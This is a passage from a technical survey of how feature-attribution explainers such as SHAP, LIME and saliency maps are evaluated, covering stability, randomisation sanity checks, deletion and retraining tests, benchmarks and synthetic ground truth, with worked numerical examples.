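so at least one of them is off by at least half the gap. If two runs of KernelSHAP return 0.30 and 0.50 for the same Shapley value, at least one is wrong by 0.10 or more, whatever the true value is. Nobody needs ground truth to draw this conclusion, which makes instability a useful warning.

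A stable explanation is not necessarily correct. An explainer that returns the same vector for every input is perfectly repeatable, and its local Lipschitz estimate is 0. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that an explainer that draws one random vector and always returns it meets three of the paper's four axioms for reliable explanations, failing only the one about redundant features. It meets the axiom about stability when the model's parameters change because its vector doesn't depend on the model.

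The mean squared error shows what stability leaves out. Let φ̂ be the attribution from one run and μ its mean over infinitely many runs. The error of a run has two parts:

φ̂ − θ = (φ̂ − μ) + (μ − θ).

Squaring both sides and averaging over runs gives

E[(φ̂ − θ)²] = E[(φ̂ − μ)²] + 2(μ − θ)·E[φ̂ − μ] + (μ − θ)².

The middle term is zero, because deviations from a mean average out to zero. The first term is the variance, and μ − θ is the bias, so

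mean squared error = variance + bias².

Suppose the true value is 0.50. Explainer A's outputs average 0.50 but vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, while explainer B always returns 0.20.

| Explainer | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error, one run | Mean squared error, average of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Someone who compared A and B only by rerunning them would choose B, even though its mean squared error is nine times as large as A's. Reruns are enough to estimate the variance, because the average of many runs approximates μ, but estimating the bias also requires a value for θ, which reruns don't provide.

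A biased explainer can still be better than an unbiased one. An explainer that averages 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.04 has a mean squared error of 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025 for a single run, a quarter of A's. A little bias can be worth accepting for more consistent answers, but judging this requires knowing roughly how large the bias is.

Whether an error counts as bias or variance also depends on what each run resamples. Using the same background rows in every KernelSHAP run causes a bias relative to the explanation computed with the full dataset. If each run draws new rows, the same error becomes variance and shows up as disagreement between runs.

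### Randomising the model

If an explainer's output does not depend on the model, it can be correct about the model only by accident. Researchers can check for this dependence without ground truth. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such checks for saliency maps, which display an image's attributions as a picture.

The model-randomisation test compares a trained network's maps with maps of the same images made after its weights are replaced with random numbers. One version starts at the output layer and randomises each layer in turn until every weight is random. Another randomises a single layer and keeps the trained weights in the others. The networks tested included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks that recognised digits or clothing. The researchers compared the maps using the rank correlation of the pixels'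 attributions, with and without their signs, and measures of visual similarity.

The data-randomisation test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it predicts those labels for more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised arbitrary labels and does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the explainer is not picking up any relationship between images and labels.

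The gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradient values as it works back through the network, which gives a cleaner map. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so people who judge maps by eye can easily miss the problem.

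Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights. The correlation with the original attributions stayed high for absolute values, but fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included. Much of the resemblance comes from the input. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so for a white digit on black, with a black baseline, every background pixel gets zero whatever the weights are. Those zeros are correct, because replacing black with black cannot change any model's output. Sundararajan and Taly showed in an earlier reply that the method passes if one keeps the signs (cited in Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*).

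Passing a randomisation test proves little about correctness. If we reverse every sign in a correct explainer's maps, they respond to randomisation exactly as much as before, so the explainer gets the same score even though every nonzero attribution now has the wrong sign. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of tests for explanations, lists the data-randomisation test under fidelity, although the test can detect only one kind of infidelity.

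Binder and colleagues found that failing the test is also hard to interpret, and that the scores are unsuitable for ranking explainers. Two unrelated maps of random noise are almost completely dissimilar, so an explainer that returned fresh noise each time would get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks look rather like noise, which improves their scores.

Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lake in a photograph, random weights above them cannot make the network respond to it, so a correct explanation gives the lake zero both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive. If one group of channels is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights, according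 to Binder and colleagues' formula. In ResNet-34, an image classifier whose skip connections carry signals around each block of layers, randomising one layer left the class scores closely correlated with the originals, so a correct explanation should hardly change.

Binder and colleagues also scored explainers by blurring the patches with the highest attributions and recording how much the model's output fell. On 1,000 photographs, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, although the gradient had done better in the randomisation test. Blurring has its own problems, so this result does not show that Guided Backpropagation is correct. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check on whether an explanation depends on the model.

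Even the yes-or-no answer can depend on the task. Most photographs in the original experiments show one centred object. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a trained network and a random one might both respond mainly to that object. They built tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

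So Guided Backpropagation responds to the model in some cases, but the evidence for this consists of example maps judged by eye. The finding that it hardly distinguishes a trained network from a random one on ordinary photographs still stands, so anyone debugging an ordinary image classifier has reason to avoid it.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two versions of the test meant to repair it. The first averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the image and randomises the network from the bottom layer up. Gradient methods did worse once averaging had removed some of their noise, but the largest gap between explainers shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second replaces similarity with the rise in the entropy of the attributions, roughly how evenly their values are spread,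 when all the weights are randomised. None of the ten explainers was best on every task. Reversing the signs of all the attributions would leave the entropy unchanged, so this version, like the original, can't detect that error.

Researchers still use the test, often with more modest aims. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that after randomisation, the rank correlation with the original explanations fell to zero and accuracy fell from about 92% to 1.5%. It also checks that its attributions add up to the model's output to within 0.000015, a stricter requirement because noise would fail it.

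*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting network, compares the trained network's explanations with those of five random networks, and also compares the random networks' explanations with each other. The random networks' explanations always resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's. The comparison among random networks serves the same purpose as Patel's noise floor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using random networks as the null hypothesis for all interpretability findings. Its title refers to a brain scan that found apparent activity in a dead fish, and the paper calls correcting for such false findings "a low bar".

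### When a correct explanation has to change

An explanation that stays constant while the model's behavior changes is wrong, and near a sharp decision boundary a correct explanation may have to change abruptly. Consider a classifier with one feature and the score f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−100x)). The score is 0.00005 at x = −0.1, 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.99995 at x = 0.1. The slope is 25 at x = 0 but only about 0.005 at x = 0.1. An explainer that reports these slopes is correct at both points, but its attribution changes by about 250 per unit of input between them, while the explainer that always returns the same number again gets a perfect stability score.

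Akhavan Rahnama uses a similar case to introduce what he calls the blame problem: when an explanation scores poorly, the evaluator may not know whether to blame the explanation or the model. If an input lies close to a decision boundary, noisy copies of it fall on both sides, so the predictions jump and the explanations may too. The explainer then scores poorly on a stability test because of the model's behaviour. Akhavan Rahnama blames the model for not being smooth, but it seems fairer to blame the test, since a classifier's predictions have to change somewhere.

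He finds the same problem in model randomisation. A network with partly random weights may still process an image in a meaningful way, so an unchanged explanation is not necessarily wrong. The ResNet-34 result is an example. He thinks the only tests that avoid the blame problem are those that compare attributions with values computed directly from a model simple enough to read.

A stability test can at least take the model's behaviour into account. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, treat each attribution as the slope of a linear prediction around x:

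E_x(z) = f(x) + φ(x)·(z − x).

For two nearby inputs, the measure takes the difference between their explanations' predictions at the midpoint and divides it by the distance between the inputs. The score at x is the largest such value among its neighbours, and lower is better. The table applies this to the model x₁ + x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1), where the model returns 2 and 2.31, and includes the ordinary stability measure for the same pair.

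| Explainer | Change in attribution per unit of input | Midpoint prediction from (1, 1) | Midpoint prediction from (1.1, 1.1) | Midpoint gap per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 1.63 | 2.10 | 2.19 | 0.67 |
| Always (0, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 2.19 |

Under the revised score, the constant explainer moves from best to worst, as it should. But the score also penalizes the Shapley values, which are exact too, because they are not slopes. It corrects the unfair ranking of the constant explainer by assuming that explanations should estimate slopes.

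### Dasgupta's consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call an explainer consistent if inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. If e(x) is the explanation of x, and x′ is another input drawn at random from the data the model will meet, then

consistency(x) = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)],

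sufficiency(x) = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) also holds for x′].

Suppose a model labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is the share of images with that explanation that the model also labels "savannah". Sufficiency is the same share taken over all images that contain a zebra, including those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". Both measures depend on the data, so an explanation that ignores marsupials may score well for an animal classifier on data from North America and badly on data from Australia.

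A constant explainer, which gives every input the same explanation, no longer gets a perfect score. Its average consistency is the probability that the model gives two random inputs the same label. This is 50% when the model predicts two classes equally often, but 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% when it puts 95% of inputs in one of them, so a high score needs to be compared with this chance level.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent and LIME is not. SHAP's attributions add up to the model's output minus a fixed number, so two inputs with identical attributions must have the same output. Consistency does not require the individual attributions to be right. An explainer that gave the whole sum to the first feature and zero to all the others would also be perfectly consistent.

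An explainer that never gives the same explanation twice also scores 100%, because each input is then compared only with itself. Dasgupta and colleagues show that nobody can verify an explainer's consistency from samples unless the explainer reuses explanations to some extent. Sufficiency is harder still to apply to attributions, because it is unclear when "income: +0.3" holds for another applicant. They therefore analyse only the consistency of LIME and SHAP.

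### Stability, correctness and plausibility

Xu-Darme and colleagues also tested whether common measures favour the same explainers. They applied seven explainers to a ResNet50 image classifier on 50 photographs that came with maps of where people look. They used the maps to measure plausibility, meaning how well an explanation fits what a person expects. As a check, they added two trivial explainers. Fake-CAM marks the whole image as important except the top-left corner, and the other always marks the centre.

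Both trivial explainers got a perfect score on the local Lipschitz measure of stability. Fake-CAM also came first on average drop, a measure of correctness based on how much the output falls when the parts of the image with low attributions are hidden. Fake-CAM marks almost everything as important, so almost nothing is hidden. The centre map matched human attention better than most of the real explainers on one of the two plausibility measures, probably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

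Among the real explainers, the gradient and Integrated Gradients did best on most measures of correctness, while two methods based on the network's internal features matched human attention best. The rankings by Lipschitz stability and by correctness had an average correlation of only 0.49, and the plausibility rankings were only weakly related to the others. These figures are imprecise because with seven explainers, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The midpoint measure agreed better with the correctness measures, but two of those use the same linear prediction, so some agreement was likely anyway.

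When a model has learned something foolish, we should expect a correct explanation of it to look implausible. If the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", its implausible attributions were useful because they exposed the fault. An explainer tuned to match human expectations might have highlighted religious words instead and hidden the fault.

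## Testing correctness by removing or changing features

If a model relied on a feature, changing that feature should change the output. Most tests of correctness use this idea because it requires no ground truth, only more queries to the model. The evaluator uses the explanation to decide how to alter the input, then checks whether the output responds as expected. The tests differ in which features they alter, what they replace them with and which response counts as good, so an explanation can do well on one test and badly on another.

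### A deletion test, step by step

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed a deletion test for image classifiers. The test replaces the pixels of an image in order of their attributions and records how quickly the probability of the predicted class falls.

The procedure is easier to follow with four features. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, built a small artificial model in which each feature is either on (1) or off (0). These are some of its outputs:

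| Features that are on | Output |
|---|---|
| all four | 20 |
| all except x₁ | 8 |
| all except x₂ | 17 |
| all except x₃ | 18 |
| all except x₄ | 19 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ and x₄ | 5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 7 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 6 |
| one or none | 0 |

The input to explain has all four features on, and the baseline has them all off. The three attributions to compare are A = (12, 3, 2, 1), B = (2, 4, 3, 1) and C = (2, 1, 4, 3). Each number in A is the drop in output when only the corresponding feature is switched off. A deletion test scores A as follows.

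1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest, which gives x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄.
2. Decide how many features to remove at a time. One is fine here. For images, Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that removing a few pixels at a time takes many queries and can upset a classifier in odd ways, while removing large blocks gives a coarse result.
3. Replace the first feature with its baseline value, then the second as well, and so on, without putting anything back.
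4. Query the model at each stage. The outputs are 20, 8, 6, 0 and 0.
5. Plot the output against the share of features removed.
6. Summarise the curve in one number, usually the area under it. With the outputs divided by 20 and straight lines between the points, the area is 0.30.

A smaller area is better because it means the output fell earlier. Removing features in B's order, starting with x₂, gives outputs of 20, 17, 5, 0 and 0, with an area of 0.40. C's order gives 20, 18, 1, 0 and 0, with an area of 0.36. A has the smallest area, so it scores best.

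This score depends only on the order of the attributions. The attribution (4, 3, 2, 1) would also get 0.30, even though switching off x₁ causes a drop three times as large as its attribution.

### What the other measures reward

In the formulas below, x∖S is the input with the features in S replaced, x[S] is the input with only those features kept, and S_k is the set of the k features with the highest attributions.

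Petsiuk and colleagues paired deletion with insertion, which starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in order of attribution:

deletion area = area under f(x∖S_k) as k goes from 0 to d (lower is better),

insertion area = area under f(x[S_k]) as k goes from 0 to d (higher is better).

Insertion rewards a ranking whose first few features are enough to bring the output back.

Two related measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues for text classifiers. They score a rationale R, meaning a set of words that supposedly led to the prediction:

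comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖R) (higher is better),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x[R]) (lower is better).

Comprehensiveness is high when the prediction depends on the rationale. Sufficiency is confusingly named, because a low value means that the rationale is enough to support the prediction by itself. Dasgupta and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, a probability over many inputs. Applying either measure to an attribution requires a cut-off. *ERASER* either takes as many top words as people marked on average in the same dataset, or averages the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. It also reports the scores of random attributions for comparison.

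The measures so far ignore the size of each attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced one that takes size into account. Let I be a random change to the input and I·φ the sum of Iᵢφᵢ over the features. Then

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²] (lower is better).

Infidelity is lower when attributions better predict how much the output changes, so the result depends on which input changes the evaluator samples. For f = x₁ + x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 1. If the test makes only these two changes, the gradient (2, 1) has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values (1.5, 0.5) have an infidelity of 0.25. If the test always sets both features to zero, the output falls by 2. The Shapley values then have an infidelity of 0, and the gradient has an infidelity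 of 1 because its components add up to 3.

Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. The gradient is the best possible explanation when the test makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, and the Shapley values are the best when it uses KernelSHAP's weighted subsets. The Shapley values first need a conversion of units, because the formula multiplies each attribution by a change in the input, as if the attribution were a slope. For example, the credit applicant with three fewer years of employment than average has a Shapley value of −6 for that feature. Multiplying it by the difference of −3 years predicts a change of +18, but the true change is −6.

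Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, ask only that larger attributions go with larger changes:

faithfulness correlation = corr(Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ, f(x) − f(x∖S)) (higher is better),

where S ranges over subsets of one fixed size. Multiplying every attribution by 10 leaves the correlation unchanged, and so does adding 100 to every attribution, since each subset contains the same number of features. The measure therefore cannot detect an error that affects all the attributions equally. With many features, Bhatt and colleagues estimate it from a random sample of subsets, so the score has a sampling error of its own.

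PGI and PGU, the prediction gaps on important and unimportant features, come from a toolkit called OpenXAI. They usually add random noise to continuous features instead of removing them:

PGI_k = E[|f(x) − f(x′)|], where x′ has noise on the features in S_k (higher is better),

PGU_k = E[|f(x) − f(x′)|], where x′ has noise on all the other features (lower is better).

PGI and PGU are each reported as the area under the curve as k varies. A ranking scores well on PGI if small perturbations to its top features change the output, and well on PGU if small perturbations to the remaining features do not. Both metrics use the absolute change in output, so a rise counts as much as a fall, whereas comprehensiveness becomes negative if the output rises.

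The next table shows scores for the three attributions for the four-feature model. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the top two features, and the infidelity and correlation tests switch off one feature at a time.

| Measure | Better | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | lower | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 | A |
| Insertion area | higher | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 | B |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 14 | 15 | 19 | C |
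| Sufficiency | lower | 19 | 13 | 14 | B |
| Infidelity | lower | 0 | 25.5 | 28 | A |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.36 | A |

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings of attributions. Every attribution they compare scores best on at least one of these metrics. The model is not especially strange, since switching a feature on never lowers its output.

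### Features that are needed and features that are enough

Two functions show why comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict. Take the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), and an explanation that names only x₁.

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | x₁ deleted | Only x₁ kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, the worst score | 0, the best score |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, the best score | 1, the worst score |

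With max, either feature is enough to produce the output, so removing x₁ doesn't change it. With min, the output depends on both features, so x₁ can't produce it alone. Both measures are right in both cases, because comprehensiveness tests whether the output depended on the named features given the rest of the input, while sufficiency tests whether those features could have produced it on their own.

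The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) for both models, so they don't show whether the features are substitutes or partners. PGI and PGU don't show this either. Adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to x₁ changes max(x₁, x₂) only when the noise is positive and min(x₁, x₂) only when it is negative, but the average absolute change is about 0.4σ for both. Adding the noise to x₂ gives the same average.

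The difference matters when a US lender rejects a loan application and must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice listing two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries.

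This is the best possible pair by sufficiency, because those two problems alone account for 5.5 of the total of 9.5, more than any other two. It is not the best by comprehensiveness, because fixing both would lower the log-odds by 5.5, while fixing delinquency and either of the interacting problems would lower them by 7. The second pair would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix or which entry in the credit file to check for mistakes. In this case, the choice of measure determines what the lender tells the applicant.

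### Inputs unlike anything the model was trained on

The main objection to removal-based tests, which applies to all the measures above, is that they use unrealistic inputs, such as a photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey. If the classifier's confidence drops, the missing pixels may have mattered, or the classifier may be responding badly to grey patches.

Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an insertion test happens to reveal an oval region on a plain background, the classifier may confidently label it a balloon. They therefore began their insertion tests with a heavily blurred image, which has no sharp edges to mislead the classifier. For deletion they used a constant colour instead of blurring, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

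The result of a deletion test can depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the training data, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The models f = x₁ and g = x₁·x₂ agree on both, and no amount of such data could distinguish them. But removing x₂ at (1, 1) by setting it to 0 leaves f at 1 and lowers g from 1 to 0.

The test correctly shows that f and g differ at (1, 0), but this doesn't mean that they differ on real inputs. An engineer who expects x₁ and x₂ to take different values one day, for instance because a sensor might fail, has good reason to care about (1, 0), but someone explaining past decisions has much less. The objection is therefore strongest when people use these scores to draw conclusions about ordinary inputs, as they usually do.

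Some tests use inputs that are less like ordinary ones than others do. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image and its first steps stay close to it, while insertion starts from a black image. This advantage is only partial, because deletion also produces a blank image if the test runs to the end. The paper also reports that insertion gives better scores to attributions spread over a wide area, and deletion to sharp ones. RISE, the explainer that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the two tests, does best on insertion, and the 2022 paper's own explainer does best on deletion.

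Another approach is to look for replacement values that disturb the model as little as possible. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) did this for models that read scanned documents, which combine text, page layout and images. They listed several candidates for each kind of input and tried every combination, replacing a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features and measuring how well the model still did its task. Testing the values is better than guessing them, but good performance after replacement is ambiguous. It may mean that the altered documents look normal to the model, or that the replacement failed to remove the information, as with the small blurred regions.

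Explainers that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, have the same problem. When a test alters inputs in the same way as the explainer, both rely on the model's odd outputs for those inputs, and the explainer can score well because of them.

### Removing features and retraining

If the problem is that the model has never seen images with grey patches, one remedy is to train on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The evaluator computes attributions for every training and test image and replaces the highest-attribution pixels, say the top 30%, with grey. The evaluator then trains a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeating this for several percentages gives a curve, as in a deletion test. Because each new model has seen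 grey patches in training, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input.

The counter-objection is that retraining produces a different model. Take f = x₁ again, with x₂ an exact copy of x₁. The correct attribution at (1, 1) is (1, 0), since f ignores x₂. If the evaluator removes x₁ and retrains, the new model learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution looks worthless. The attribution (0, 1), which is completely wrong about f, leads the evaluator to remove x₂. The new model then uses x₁ and also loses no accuracy, so ROAR gives the two attributions the same score.

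ROAR measures whether the removed features contained information about the label that the other features lack. This result describes the data, but an auditor needs to know about the existing model. *ERASER* notes that its scores resemble ROAR's but reuse the existing model. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR from their framework for comparing measures because it changes the model.

Retraining can also let a model use clues created by the removal itself. If an explainer picks out the exact outline of a bird and the evaluator paints that region grey, the retrained model could learn to recognise birds from the shape of the grey region. Accuracy would then stay high because the explainer located the bird precisely, yet ROAR would give the explainer a poor score. ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Comparing ten explainers at five percentages takes 50 training runs, before any repeats to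 measure the noise between runs. Because accuracy is an average over a whole test set, ROAR cannot score the explanation of a single prediction.

A deletion test queries the model being explained, but on inputs that may be unlike its training data. ROAR avoids this by retraining on the modified data, which means it tests a different model. For someone who wants to know about a particular model, unfamiliar inputs seem the more manageable problem, because an evaluator can at least try several replacement values and see whether the ranking of explainers holds.

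### A benchmark on 32 tabular datasets

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 classification datasets. Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and reports the change in output. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, another model that combines many decision trees. They chose up to five inputs per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three misclassified. They scored every explanation on five measures, two of which concern correctness.

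The Faithfulness Estimate correlates the attributions with the changes in output when the test alters the features. Selectivity is a deletion test that replaces features one by one. The table gives the range of average scores across groups of models with similar predictive performance.

| Explainer | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
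| KernelSHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Feature Ablation scores far higher than the other explainers on the Faithfulness Estimate. But it measures the same changes in output that the Faithfulness Estimate checks. If both used the same replacement values and read the same output, the correlation would be exactly 1. Pereira and colleagues suggest that this shared logic explains the high scores, and they recommend Selectivity for a fairer comparison. On Selectivity the differences almost disappear, with the three averages within any one group at most about 0.04 apart.

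The near-tie could mean that the three rankings are about equally good or that Selectivity is not sensitive enough to separate them. Scores for random rankings, like those in *ERASER*, would help decide between these explanations. If random rankings also scored around 0.5, we would learn very little from the measure.

Saifullah and colleagues' results on documents raise a similar doubt. They tested 13 explainers with 17 measures on eight datasets and found Occlusion the most faithful overall. Occlusion covers parts of the input and records the change in output, which is also how removal-based measures work. Covering a part is a direct way to find out whether the model needs it, so a win on these measures is still evidence for Occlusion, but weaker evidence than it would be for an explainer that works differently. They also found that some of the measures agreed with each other moderately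 or strongly, and judged two unreliable, one of them a version of infidelity with a noisy baseline.

KernelSHAP may have done poorly in the tabular benchmark partly because it had too few samples. Pereira and colleagues gave it 200 per explanation, while the official software would use 2,148 by default for a dataset with 50 features. Their largest dataset has 1,776 features, so the regression had to estimate at least 1,776 attributions from 200 samples. The average KernelSHAP score on correctly classified inputs fell from 0.57 for the least accurate group of models to 0.28 for the most accurate. The more accurate models also tended to have explanations spread over more features, so the fixed number of samples could produce that decline even if accuracy had no effect.

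LIME was the most stable of the three explainers when the input changed slightly, but it had the lowest Faithfulness Estimate. Pereira and colleagues limit their claim that LIME is unreliable to the kernel settings they tested. The scores differed little between correctly and incorrectly classified inputs, so an accurate prediction did not imply a good explanation.

### Steering a language model

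Researchers can also intervene inside a model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did so with GPT-2 Small, the early language model from the circuit experiments. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrote the model's internal activity as 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then used SHAP to attribute the probes' outputs to the features.

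The test covered 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each feature's activity at the last word piece of a sentence, a technique called steering, and measured how this changed the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They then compared these effects with each feature's SHAP value, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

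| Attribution | Rank correlation with the size of the effect | Rank correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The two SHAP correlations with size were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but weak. With 116 features, each had a standard error of about 0.09. Neither SHAP correlation with direction was significant. For the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, much higher than their correlations with the steering effects. Agreement between explainers was therefore a poor guide to what happened in the language model.

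Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging SHAP values over many sentences destroys information about direction. This is probably because positive and negative values largely cancel. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in the 2,000 test sentences and in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random draws from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. A nonlinear probe has the same problem, because swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every Shapley value. The linear probe's weights don't cancel in this way, which may be why they predicted direction best.

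Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared the averaged values with each sentence's own SHAP values on 100 sentences, switching features off instead of increasing them. Among the active features, the sentence's own values had a small positive correlation with the direction of the effect, 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network. The averaged values had negative correlations of −0.311 and −0.438, respectively.

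Even the sentence-level correlations are low, but this does not necessarily mean that the SHAP values are wrong. SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions measured effects on the language model. The SHAP values for the linear probe are exact, so computation error cannot explain any mismatch there. A feature can contain information about sentiment that the probe uses but that does not affect the language model's next-word prediction. The experiment is good evidence against using SHAP on a probe to find out what drives the language model. Testing whether SHAP was correct about the probe would require measuring the probe's output after each intervention.

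## Testing correctness against known answers

A removal test scores an attribution without comparing it to a known correct one. The alternative is to set up a case where the evaluator knows the correct attribution, run the explainer on it and measure the error. Researchers either train a model on data they generated from their own formula, or explain a model simple enough that they can read the correct attribution from its parameters.

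### Answers built into the data

With synthetic data, the designer decides which features matter. Akhavan Rahnama's review describes a generator called Orange Skin, which draws ten independent random features and makes the label depend only on the squares of the first four. An explainer applied to a model trained on this data should assign importance to those four features and none to the other six. However, this answer key is the same for every input. If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.1, the first feature adds 9 to the sum of squares and the second adds 0.01, but both count as equally important in the key.

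Seneca-RC, a generator by Guidotti (2020), labels data with a formula built from polynomial terms, which can include sines and cosines. For each input x, it finds the nearest point on the decision boundary of the explained model and uses the derivative of the formula at that point as the known answer. The answers vary between inputs only if the formula is curved, because a linear formula such as 2x₁ − x₂ has the same derivative, (2, −1), everywhere.

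OpenXAI, the toolkit that includes PGI and PGU, has a generator that draws inputs from several separate clusters of normally distributed points. Each cluster has its own random mask that sets which features affect the label there.

All these keys describe the formula that produced the labels, while the explainer describes the model trained on those labels. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenXAI's answers hold for the most accurate possible model, which an ordinary training run may not produce. Akhavan Rahnama plotted a network trained on four such clusters. For one cluster, the mask ruled out the feature on the horizontal axis, but the network used that feature at the nearest decision boundary. The blame problem recurs here, because an explainer that credited the feature would be right about the network but wrong according to the key.

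The simulated loan data of Ragodos and colleagues shows how hard such a mismatch is to interpret. Their formula adds 0.1 to an applicant's score for being married and 5 for each standard deviation of credit score. They trained a neural network that predicted approvals with 86% accuracy, and SHAP gave one married applicant a negative attribution for marriage. SHAP may have been wrong about the network, or the network may have learned a small negative effect of marriage, which would hardly have hurt its accuracy. Ragodos and colleagues counted either cause as a failure because they were testing whether SHAP reveals facts about the data, but a test of whether SHAP explains the network correctly has to distinguish between the two.

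A test on language-model features has a similar gap. Xie and Al-Moubayed used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one known edit, and checked whether attributions ranked the features changed by the edit above randomly chosen ones. SHAP ranked a changed feature above a random one 79% of the time when the edit inserted something, but only 52% of the time when it removed something, close to the 50% expected by chance. The known answers are based on what changed in the text, and the probe that SHAP was explaining may not use all of it. The low score for removals is therefore a reason to investigate SHAP, but not proof of an error.

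### Answers read from the model

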